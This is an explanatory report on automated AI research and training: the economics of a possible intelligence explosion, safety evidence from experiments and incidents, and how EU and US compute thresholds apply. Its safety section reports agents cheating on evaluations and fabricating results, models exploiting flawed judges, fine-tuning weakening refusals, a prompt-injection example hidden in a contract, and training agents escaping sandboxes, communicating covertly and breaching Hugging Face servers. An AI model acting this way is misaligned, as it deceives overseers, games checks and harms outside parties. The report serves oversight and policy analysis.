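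Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities, such as coding and mathematics, than across all the abilities that matter to the economy. The contract company might see models get much better at rewriting training code but only a little better at judging an indemnity clause.

### The case that an explosion is possible

Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper is the most prominent argument for taking a much faster loop seriously. Chan's co-authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The company employees signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

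In these models, an intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, and the analysis focuses on improvements in software. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* treats software as one of three feedback loops. The software loop is the fastest because a developer can use a better model almost immediately, while better chips must first be manufactured.

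Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs. If λ were still 0.6 at that scale, which is uncertain, a thousandfold increase in effort would raise the pace 63-fold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report for Epoch AI in which Phil Trammell, another of the nine economists, argues that limits on working in parallel could delay runaway growth even after full automation.

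Chan and colleagues take their estimates of the returns to research from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated λ/β for three areas of AI research in work published by Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half.

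A ratio above 1 doesn't by itself produce such a short timetable. In the simple model, if software efficiency starts by tripling each year, the time until the pace is ten times faster is

0.9 / ((λ − β) × ln 3) years.

With λ at 0.6, the time is about 8 years if λ/β is 1.2 (β = 0.5) and about 3 years if λ/β is 1.9. Shortening it to 1.5 years requires stronger feedback or a sudden jump at the start of full automation. Chan and colleagues expect AI researchers to become smarter and faster as well as more numerous, which would strengthen the feedback. But the estimates of λ/β are highly uncertain and come from a period when people did the research.

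In the simple model, growth also becomes infinite within a finite time, after about 9 years in the slower example. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this can happen only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation of models takes at least three months, no more than 40 generations fit into ten years, and capability stays finite however much each one improves. This is a strong objection to an intelligence explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it, which requires infinite growth, but a much weaker objection to Chan and colleagues' version, because growth can be faster than exponential, and fast enough to compress years of progress into months, without becoming infinite.

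Chan and colleagues suggest avoiding long training runs by continuing to improve the same model through post-training, though they admit that nobody knows how far this can go. They also caution that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. In coding and mathematics, models can generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed, but a biology experiment gives slower and noisier feedback. Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that Chan and colleagues regard an explosion as far from certain.

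In an August 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, other experts gave lower odds of a speed-up than the paper's tone might suggest. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing (chips and software efficiency combined) would triple by 2029, and practised forecasters gave 8%. Both groups answered before agents took over most of the coding at Anthropic, so their estimates may be out of date.

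### Whether experiments need too much computing

Economists disagree most about whether a laboratory with plenty of AI researchers would run out of computing power for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. If people already need that much computing to test their ideas, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

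The outcome depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists often write research effort as

*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where *L* is labour, *E* is computing for experiments, and a higher ρ means that one can more easily replace the other. Both inputs start at 1 here, and only labour increases:

| | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to replace (ρ = 0.5) | 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 |
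| Hard to replace (ρ = −1) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

In the second row, AI labour can at most double research effort, so an explosion driven by software alone would stall almost immediately.

The strongest evidence for a bottleneck is that some improvements work only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who produced the two lowest pretraining estimates in the earlier table, found that software has progressed faster at frontier scale than at small scale. Small experiments could therefore miss the most valuable ideas. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 leaves it at 100.

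People who doubt the bottleneck reply that developers already predict the results of large runs from much smaller ones, and that more research could improve those predictions. A laboratory with enough computing power for ten full-size runs a year can test ten ideas at full size or 1,000 ideas at a hundredth of the size. Better researchers also waste fewer experiments. If one idea in 20 works today and AI researchers learn to pick ideas of which one in five works, the same chips produce four times as many successes. Cunningham and colleagues respond to Gundlach's finding by pointing out that developers may have found large-scale methods because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed supply, they would have reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

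These replies have limits. Picking better ideas can raise the number of successes at most 20-fold in this example, because every attempt would then succeed. Predictions from small runs have worked best for familiar methods, where developers know roughly how the results change with size. Karpathy's changes carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one, which is encouraging, but the gap between a small experiment and a frontier run is much larger.

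Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, also among the nine economists, used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing to try to measure how easily each replaces the other, but the results were inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and nobody has established whether they do. The dispute therefore depends on how well a test at 1% of full size predicts the full-size result, which the large laboratories could probably answer from their own records.

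### What commercial tools change

Most commercial training tools barely change *A* in these economic models, because *A* is the efficiency of the best software anyone has. AutoScientist can give a hospital or law firm access to training methods that experts already know, which may be very valuable to the customer but doesn't raise *A*.

Suppose the best methods become three times more efficient each year, and the contract company uses methods that are two years old. A tool that cuts the delay to six months makes the company's training about five times (3^1.5) more efficient. The company gets that gain once, and afterwards its methods improve at the same pace as the best methods, six months behind them. There is also no feedback loop, because the company's finished model reads contracts and does no AI research.

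Mirendil's models are different because the company uses them to develop new ones. Whether that advances the frontier depends on whether the agents find better methods or only apply known ones at lower cost, and Mirendil-Base doesn't show which they do. Small developers sometimes contribute new methods, such as Muon, which came from the speedrun. If automated tools allow thousands more people to run serious experiments, they could find more such methods, although many would repeat each other's work, which would limit the benefit, an effect represented by λ.

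Commercial tools can also speed up AI development through revenue, though more slowly. Customers who train more models pay for more computing, and suppliers can use that revenue to build more capacity. Cunningham and colleagues include this kind of economic feedback in a fuller version of their model, where it can produce acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so by itself.

Spreading know-how also changes who would benefit from an acceleration. Chan and colleagues fear that a small lead could become decisive, but they say the spread of technology might prevent this. The same tools would also let more groups start a loop of their own, which would make it harder for regulators to monitor them all.

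### Measurements that would narrow the range

To estimate the return to research, economists need to know how much computing has been used to train models since 2024 and how research spending breaks down. Developers have mostly kept the computing figures private, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend on running AI agents for research. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Without a starting level, this could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, and the second would matter far more.

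Cunningham and colleagues propose studying the link between capability and research effort with a randomised trial that measures how much a more capable model adds to productivity. They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing to see how well each can replace the other. Because this would be expensive, they propose using AI labour instead, or asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

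Doubling labour is probably too small a change to show whether labour easily replaces experiments. In the table above, doubling gives 1.5 if it does and 1.3 if it doesn't, and a manager's guess can't distinguish the two. A tenfold increase gives 4.3 or 1.8. No laboratory can hire ten times as many researchers for a test, but it could give some teams ten times as many agents and hold their computing for experiments constant.

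Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will resolve the disagreement, because experts with different assumptions about how AI research works can interpret the same data as consistent with their own views. This is likely with measures such as the share of code written by AI, which optimists and sceptics both expect to rise. The result of a tenfold trial would be harder to dismiss if both sides wrote down their predictions first, although a result from this year's agents might not hold for next year's.

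## Safety evidence from experiments and incidents

Automated training can go wrong in at least three ways. A research loop can raise a score without improving the model, fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken safeguards, and agents can take actions they weren't authorized to take. These risks need separate evidence, because an agent that never leaves its sandbox can still produce a model that has lost its safeguards.

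### How a flawed score changes the model

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop much like one the contract company might buy. Self-improving agents reported a perfect score on 47 contract-analysis tests, but in a clean sandbox without tools, the same skill passed only 32 (68.1%). The researchers noticed that the agents were cheating because the tests happened to include a case that no honest agent could pass. Their language-model judge was also unreliable. They had tuned it on 15 code directories until it agreed with people 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 it agreed only 51.9% of the time.

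When a judge's verdicts serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, its mistakes can end up in the trained weights. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small open-weight models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering gave a higher expected score only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer. To teach the models caution, Yue and Vance made the judge strict. In one set-up, it accepted only answers that it rated more than 98% likely to be right, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it rated 96% likely.

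The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, in questions not used in training. It still named the capitals of present-day states. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it still had the knowledge. To confirm the cause, they took a more lenient grader and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers. The model refused 5% of the capitals when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

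Random mistakes did much less damage. When a grader rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, the model memorised the rewarded ones, but its wrong answers to new questions earned rewards no more often than chance. A judge's bias against a whole category is more dangerous because the model can recognise the category in new questions. If the contract company's judge were biased against unusual but valid termination clauses, the finished model might stop commenting on them.

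Ordinary measurements might not reveal this, because the judges changed which questions the models refused without changing how many. Models trained by the strict judges refused about 26 known answers per 100 new questions, the same as models trained with equally strict random rejections. Adding more judges didn't help, because they tended to reject the same kinds of answers. A majority vote of five removed 85% of the category in one model and 95% in the other. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found a similar problem in models trained to get approval from a judge that had no answer key. A panel of three models from different families accepted 55% of the resulting wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. Making the judge write its own answer before grading worked much better.

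More training gives a model more chances to exploit a flaw. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied worthless answers that judges sometimes accept, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". A model learns such a trick only if it produces the answer and the judge rewards it, so the expected number of rewards per training step is

*N* × *p* × *f*,

where *N* is the number of answers per step, *p* is how often the model produces the trick, and *f* is how often the judge accepts it. In the 12 main runs where a trick caught on, the first to do so was always the one with the highest value of this product.

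Suppose the model uses a trick in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. With 256 answers per step, as in these experiments, the trick earns about 3 rewards per step. Tricks caught on after collecting between 234 and 804 rewards. At a steady 3 per step, 500 rewards would take about 160 steps, but each reward makes the trick more common, so the total would reach 500 sooner. A run that might look clean at step 50 would therefore show the trick by step 300. An automated tool adds a second round of selection. If it trains 100 versions and keeps the one with the highest score, it will favour any version in which a trick has caught on.

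Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a trick is often the only rewarded answer in a group and so has a larger effect on the weights. The original model used a trick in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues had to add tricks to its fine-tuning data. Without that addition, no trick caught on within 300 steps. The experiment therefore explains how exploitation starts but doesn't show that it is common.

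*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) starts from the observation that machine-learning benchmarks often remain informative despite heavy reuse. A separate final test is still safer. In *SoL-Pi* (2026), the researchers fixed the rules for accepting a change before the search began, and they rejected any candidate that failed the final test rather than tuning it further.

### When a model cheats on its evaluation

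Cheating also makes it harder to find out how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

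| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on six and fails one. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the evaluator excludes the six tasks, and 90% if cheating counts as success. None of these numbers measures how many of the six tasks the model could have solved honestly. In METR's test, excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the estimate that excludes cheating is so uncertain.

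METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report, though METR writes that their review did not change its conclusions.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest as a training agent among the models in TrainExplorer's results. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. A customer who lets such an agent both train a model and write the report on it has little reason to trust the report.

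METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably also catch more serious misbehaviour. METR would worry more if a later model appeared much better behaved, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. An automated loop could cause this by accident if it discards every version that a monitor flags, because it would keep the versions the monitor can't catch along with the honest ones.

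### What fine-tuning can undo

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Researchers measure the loss of this behaviour with the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. The rate is close to zero for a well-trained model, according to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could raise the rate even when the user did not intend to raise it.

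In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow task could change its behaviour far outside that task. Models trained only to write insecure code also expressed hostility to humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, as *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) recounts. That training data was harmful, so a customer with ordinary business data has more reason to worry about Qi's result than Betley's, unless the data contains many examples of bad practice.

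Researchers confirmed in 2026 that training on harmless data can still weaken a model's safeguards. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially weakened the safety of two open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful examples did. AutoScientist also uses LoRA, and one of its published models is for maths. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuned audio models could still recognise harmful requests but refused fewer of them, so the training had changed how the models used their knowledge, as with the refused capitals.

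Other results are more encouraging. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that four open-weight models trained to use tools safely kept 84% of their safety gains after further training for helpfulness. The experiment tested whether agents avoid accidental harm, not whether they refuse harmful requests, which may partly explain the difference. Goel (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, estimated safety risk continuously during fine-tuning and limited changes to the weights when it rose. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters stayed safe and remained competitive at their tasks, so fine-tuning does not necessarily remove safeguards.

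An automated service may fine-tune the same model many times, and small losses in safety could add up. As a hypothetical example, if each round preserved 84% of the remaining safety gains, about 42% (0.84⁵) would be left after five rounds. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that current defences give only temporary protection because they assume a single round of training on a fixed dataset.

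The most direct test of repeated self-improvement comes from agents that store their experience in memory instead of changing their weights. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measured the attack success rate every 20 steps. The rate rose sharply at first, then stayed high, and did not return to its original level for any of the models. This is only indirect evidence about automated fine-tuning, because updating weights may have different effects from storing past successes in memory.

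Win rates don't measure refusals, so vendors would have to test those separately before and after each job. A few hundred requests are enough for a basic test. If a finished model refuses all of 300 varied harmful requests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its attack success rate for similar requests is about 3/300, or 1%. The vendor would have to keep these requests out of the search, or the tool might produce a model that refuses only those.

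The contract company's staff might never ask the model for anything dangerous, but the model will read documents written by other companies. A supplier could hide an instruction in a contract telling the model to report no risks. The company should test whether fine-tuning has made its model more likely to obey instructions in the documents it reads.

### Agents outside their permitted scope

The most serious known incident began in OpenAI's training runs. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May 2026 an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried, but failed, to break into an internal service that supplied software packages. In later runs, agents used the same service to leave one another messages, and by 26 May some had reached the internet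 without permission.

On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the run could continue. A week later, the package service failed, and staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They removed the agents' access, closed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the evaluations on 7 July.

The next day, agents found another way to communicate and get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of its servers' worker processes and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. It paused some of its training and has since planned tighter network controls and closer monitoring of agents' reasoning.

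OpenAI let outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the evaluation. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up the transcript check the agents were trying to defeat.

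The attack is weak evidence about how an agent would behave while training a contract model. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, and the agents' task was to exploit software. OpenAI had also started tens of thousands of agents, most of which never joined the message board. The events in May are more relevant because they began with a spreadsheet and a missing scientific file. A training agent could easily face a similar obstacle, such as a dataset it can't download or a target score that no model can reach.

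Training may have taught the agents to behave this way, but this is unproven. Some of the agents in the July attack ran on an internal model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. If breaking the rules helped that model complete training tasks, reinforcement learning would have made it more likely to break them again. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

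Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude models had also breached three organisations during the company's cybersecurity tests. These cases show that agents at two leading laboratories have left their permitted environments and affected real companies, but not how often this happens.

### Automated researchers that reduce alignment failures

The same kind of research loop can also make models safer. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten unwanted behaviours in small open-weight models. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and compared results. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

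Each method's score was the geometric mean of its improvement on three to five benchmarks, with the improvement measured as a share of the distance from the original model to a perfect score. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, an ordinary average would give it 60%, but the geometric mean gives it zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. The best methods achieved these scores:

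| Unwanted behaviour | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed goal (reward hacking) | 96% |
| Stating what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in documents or tool results | 79% |
| Answering harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak | 67% |
| Letting demographic groups influence its answers | 60% |
| Revealing or misusing personal information | 57% |
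| Seeking unnecessary power | 41% |
| Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Hiding uncertainty | 39% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents were trying to improve their scores on these benchmarks, so results on tests they never saw are more convincing. The top method beat the untrained model on a separate benchmark for each of the ten behaviours. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In long simulated conversations designed to provoke the unwanted behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every case. Results didn't generalise when agents optimised for only one benchmark, so the variety of tests appears to have been important.

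The comparison with human researchers is less even. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers submitted between one and seven ideas per behaviour and couldn't revise them after seeing results, while the agents typically tested about 150 methods and learned from each one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

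The cost difference is still large. At the reported $4 an hour for each agent's model use, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128, plus the GPUs. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is a promising sign that models could help align their successors. But Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts to improve the audit score used to measure the gap, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The result may therefore overstate how close the version trained on Sonnet 5's data is to the released model in ordinary use.

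Some agents cheated even while working on safety. A monitor and a follow-up review confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but others imitated the test or tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their code. None of the reported winning methods came from cheating. But the reviewer and the agents both ran on Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots, and the true rate could be higher.

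The agents succeeded on problems that people already knew how to measure. Nobody knows whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, or whether the agents could find a failure that has no benchmark. A half-hour training run also gives quick feedback, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

### Can weak models supervise stronger ones?

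People will find it harder to supervise AI once it is better than they are at the work they are checking. Anthropic's earlier study, by Wen and colleagues, used two small models to imitate this situation. The weaker model labelled the training data, and the agents looked for ways to train the stronger model without inheriting the weaker one's mistakes. The measure of success was the

performance gap recovered = (trained model − weak model) / (strong model's potential − weak model),

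where the strong model's potential is its accuracy after training on correct labels. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, recovering 0.23 of the gap means a score of 64.6%, and recovering 0.97 means 79.4%.

Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, so they had many more attempts than the people did, as in Chen and colleagues' study.

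The result was hard to transfer. Two methods that the agents had found on chat data both worked on maths, but only one worked on code. When the researchers tried another leading method with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They suspect they adapted the method badly, but the method may also have depended on particular features of the small models.

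The agents found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. They picked lucky random seeds and worked out some of the hidden test answers by submitting slightly different predictions and watching the score. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers fixed some flaws, and the agents found others. The agents had unlimited access to the test that produced the 0.97 result and used it to guide their search, so the results on maths and code are better evidence that the methods work.

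### What a person can approve

How well requiring a person to approve every change guards against all three risks depends on what the reviewer can see. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless-looking examples that weaken safeguards can get past content filters, and a reviewer who reads the fine-tuning data might find nothing wrong with it either. A reviewer checking the judge in Yue and Vance's experiment might have noticed one correct answer that the judge had rejected, but would have had to connect 11 such mistakes among 750 questions to see the pattern.

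A reviewer can also have the right information and make the wrong decision. OpenAI's staff knew in June that agents were using the package service as a message board, and they let the run continue. The decision looks bad now, but the staff didn't know what would happen two weeks later. People who approve hundreds of harmless actions also tend to expect the next one to be harmless.

The number of decisions to review is a separate problem. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents ran 1,797 trials without a person choosing the proposals. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. If 2.4% of the trials involved cheating, as in Chen and colleagues' study, a reviewer who caught 80% of the roughly 43 cases would miss about nine.

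Reviewing only the changes that the loop keeps would take far less time. Karpathy's agent kept 20 of about 700 changes, and a person could review those 20 in under three and a half hours. This is a sensible way to check results, because a discarded change can't affect the final model, but it doesn't prevent harmful actions during the run. If an agent breaks into another company's server, reviewing its code later won't undo the damage. Limits on network access and accounts therefore have to be in place before the agent starts.

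Reviewers can use AI to read the records, but that AI needs checking too. After the Hugging Face attack, three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review and spent roughly $400,000 in free model credits. They had to leave much of the reading to agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". Chen and colleagues made their agents' work easier to follow by requiring a short paper on each method before training and using a monitor to check that the code matched the paper. Wen and colleagues write that checking their agents' ideas currently takes people much less time than inventing them would. They expect checking to become harder if agents pursue high scores without having to explain their methods.

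People are most useful for questioning the goal, which an agent may never do. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that kept pursuing its assigned score even when it had other measurements and an explanation of what users needed. When people checked the results between runs, the problem shrank but didn't disappear. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) adds that a better average can hide serious harm to one part of the data, so a reviewer should also check each part separately. At the contract company, a lawyer could compare the old and new models on each type of clause, including clauses that the new model no longer comments on. That would probably catch more problems than approving every change to the learning rate.

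## Laws, company commitments and proposals for oversight

None of the AI laws described here would require the contract company to have a lawyer compare its old and new models. The laws apply mainly to developers of very large models, with size measured by the amount of computing used in training. Every frontier laboratory is above the thresholds, but most sellers and buyers of automated fine-tuning are far below them. Startups such as Mirendil, whose agents pretrain whole models, are close to one of the thresholds.

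| | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | Full duties, including those for systemic risk | Full duties |
| Startup whose agents pretrain a model | Basic duties above 10²³ operations, full duties above 10²⁵ | None below 10²⁶ operations, then light duties until yearly revenue passes $500 million |
| Seller of automated fine-tuning | Usually none as a model provider | None, unless it trains a frontier model itself |
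| The seller's customer | Usually none as a model provider, but rules for sensitive uses such as recruitment | None, unless it trains a frontier model itself |

### What $10 million of computing buys

The laws set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report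 serious incidents and keep the model secure. The threshold in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) is 10²⁶ FLOP, as it is in the New York and Illinois laws.

Mirendil-Base cost less than $10 million in computing. Suppose a developer spends the full $10 million on GPUs at $2 an hour, and each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum. The money buys 5 million hours, so the total is

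5,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is well above 10²³, which costs about $140,000 to reach on the same assumptions. A coding model of this size would therefore probably count as general-purpose in Europe, where the Commission treats code as a kind of text. Its training compute would be below the level at which Europe presumes systemic risk, and about a fourteenth of California's threshold.

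At these prices, spending $10 million would fall just short of the 10²⁵ threshold, and spending $14 million would exceed it. Ten million would also be enough if GPUs cost half as much or worked twice as fast. A developer could also exceed the threshold by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, since many chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast and the Commission counts every operation equally. A provider only has to estimate its total to within 30%, which is a wide margin for a model this close to the threshold.

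Automated research also makes it less clear which computing counts toward the threshold. The guidelines let a developer leave out computing that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory experiments that lead to a better training method. At a company like Mirendil, agents run the experiments and learn many of the lessons. Suppose the experiments take 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the final run takes 4 × 10²⁴. Only the final run counts if people drew the lessons, but if agents did, a literal reading counts both, and the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ exceeds the threshold. The Commission probably didn't write the phrase with agents in mind, and it notes that its list of exclusions may change as the technology develops.

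Distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers, can lower the total computing a developer has to count. The developer must include the computing that produced the answers, unless the answers are public, but not the computing that trained the large model. The Commission can still designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

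Mirendil could now afford to train a much larger model. Its November funding round would buy about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same prices, seven times the threshold in the state laws. But most of the duties in those laws apply only to "large" frontier developers, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and money from investors isn't revenue. A smaller frontier developer in California has to report critical safety incidents and, when it releases a model, publish basic details such as the model's intended uses. It can't mislead people about catastrophic risks or retaliate against staff who report them, but it doesn't have to publish a plan for managing those risks.

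The California Legislature chose this deliberately, to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It acknowledged that their models might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that the state might then need more legislation. If training efficiency triples every year, as some estimates suggest, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, or roughly $15 million at today's prices. Its developer would then have no duties under the state laws, although the model would be just as capable. Europe can adjust its threshold without passing a new act, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's plans for 2026.

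### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

The European Commission says a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing as training the original.

For a standard language model, training takes about 6 × *P* × *D* operations, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Suppose the contract company fine-tunes a model with 30 billion parameters on 30 million tokens, perhaps 30,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each:

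6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10⁶) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

At the speed and price assumed earlier, this takes less than four GPU-hours and costs about $7.50. If the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, it used 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the threshold of a third of that is about 110,000 times the company's total. When the original figure is unknown and the modifier can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold for models without systemic risk at a third of 10²³ FLOP, about 6,000 times what this job uses. An automated search with 1,000 training runs would use a sixth of that threshold, even if the discarded runs counted, which they probably don't.

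The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances. If a fine-tuning job were large enough, the customer would usually be responsible, because under the guidelines the provider is the company that has a model built and puts it on the market, not the company that builds it. A vendor like Adaption could therefore run the whole search while the customer took on duties it didn't have the staff to meet, although those duties would cover only the modification.

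The state laws are even less likely to reach a fine-tuner. They count later fine-tuning toward a model's total computing, but the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing the person "has used, or intends to use". On the most natural reading, a law firm that fine-tunes someone else's very large model isn't a frontier developer.

Measuring a modification by the amount of computing it uses makes sense for capabilities, because training on a few thousand examples rarely turns a weak model into a strong one. It works badly for safeguards, which even a $7.50 training job on harmless data could weaken. The Commission could in principle find that such a job had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, because the one-third rule is only indicative. But neither the vendor nor the customer has to test for this, so the Commission would be unlikely to find out.

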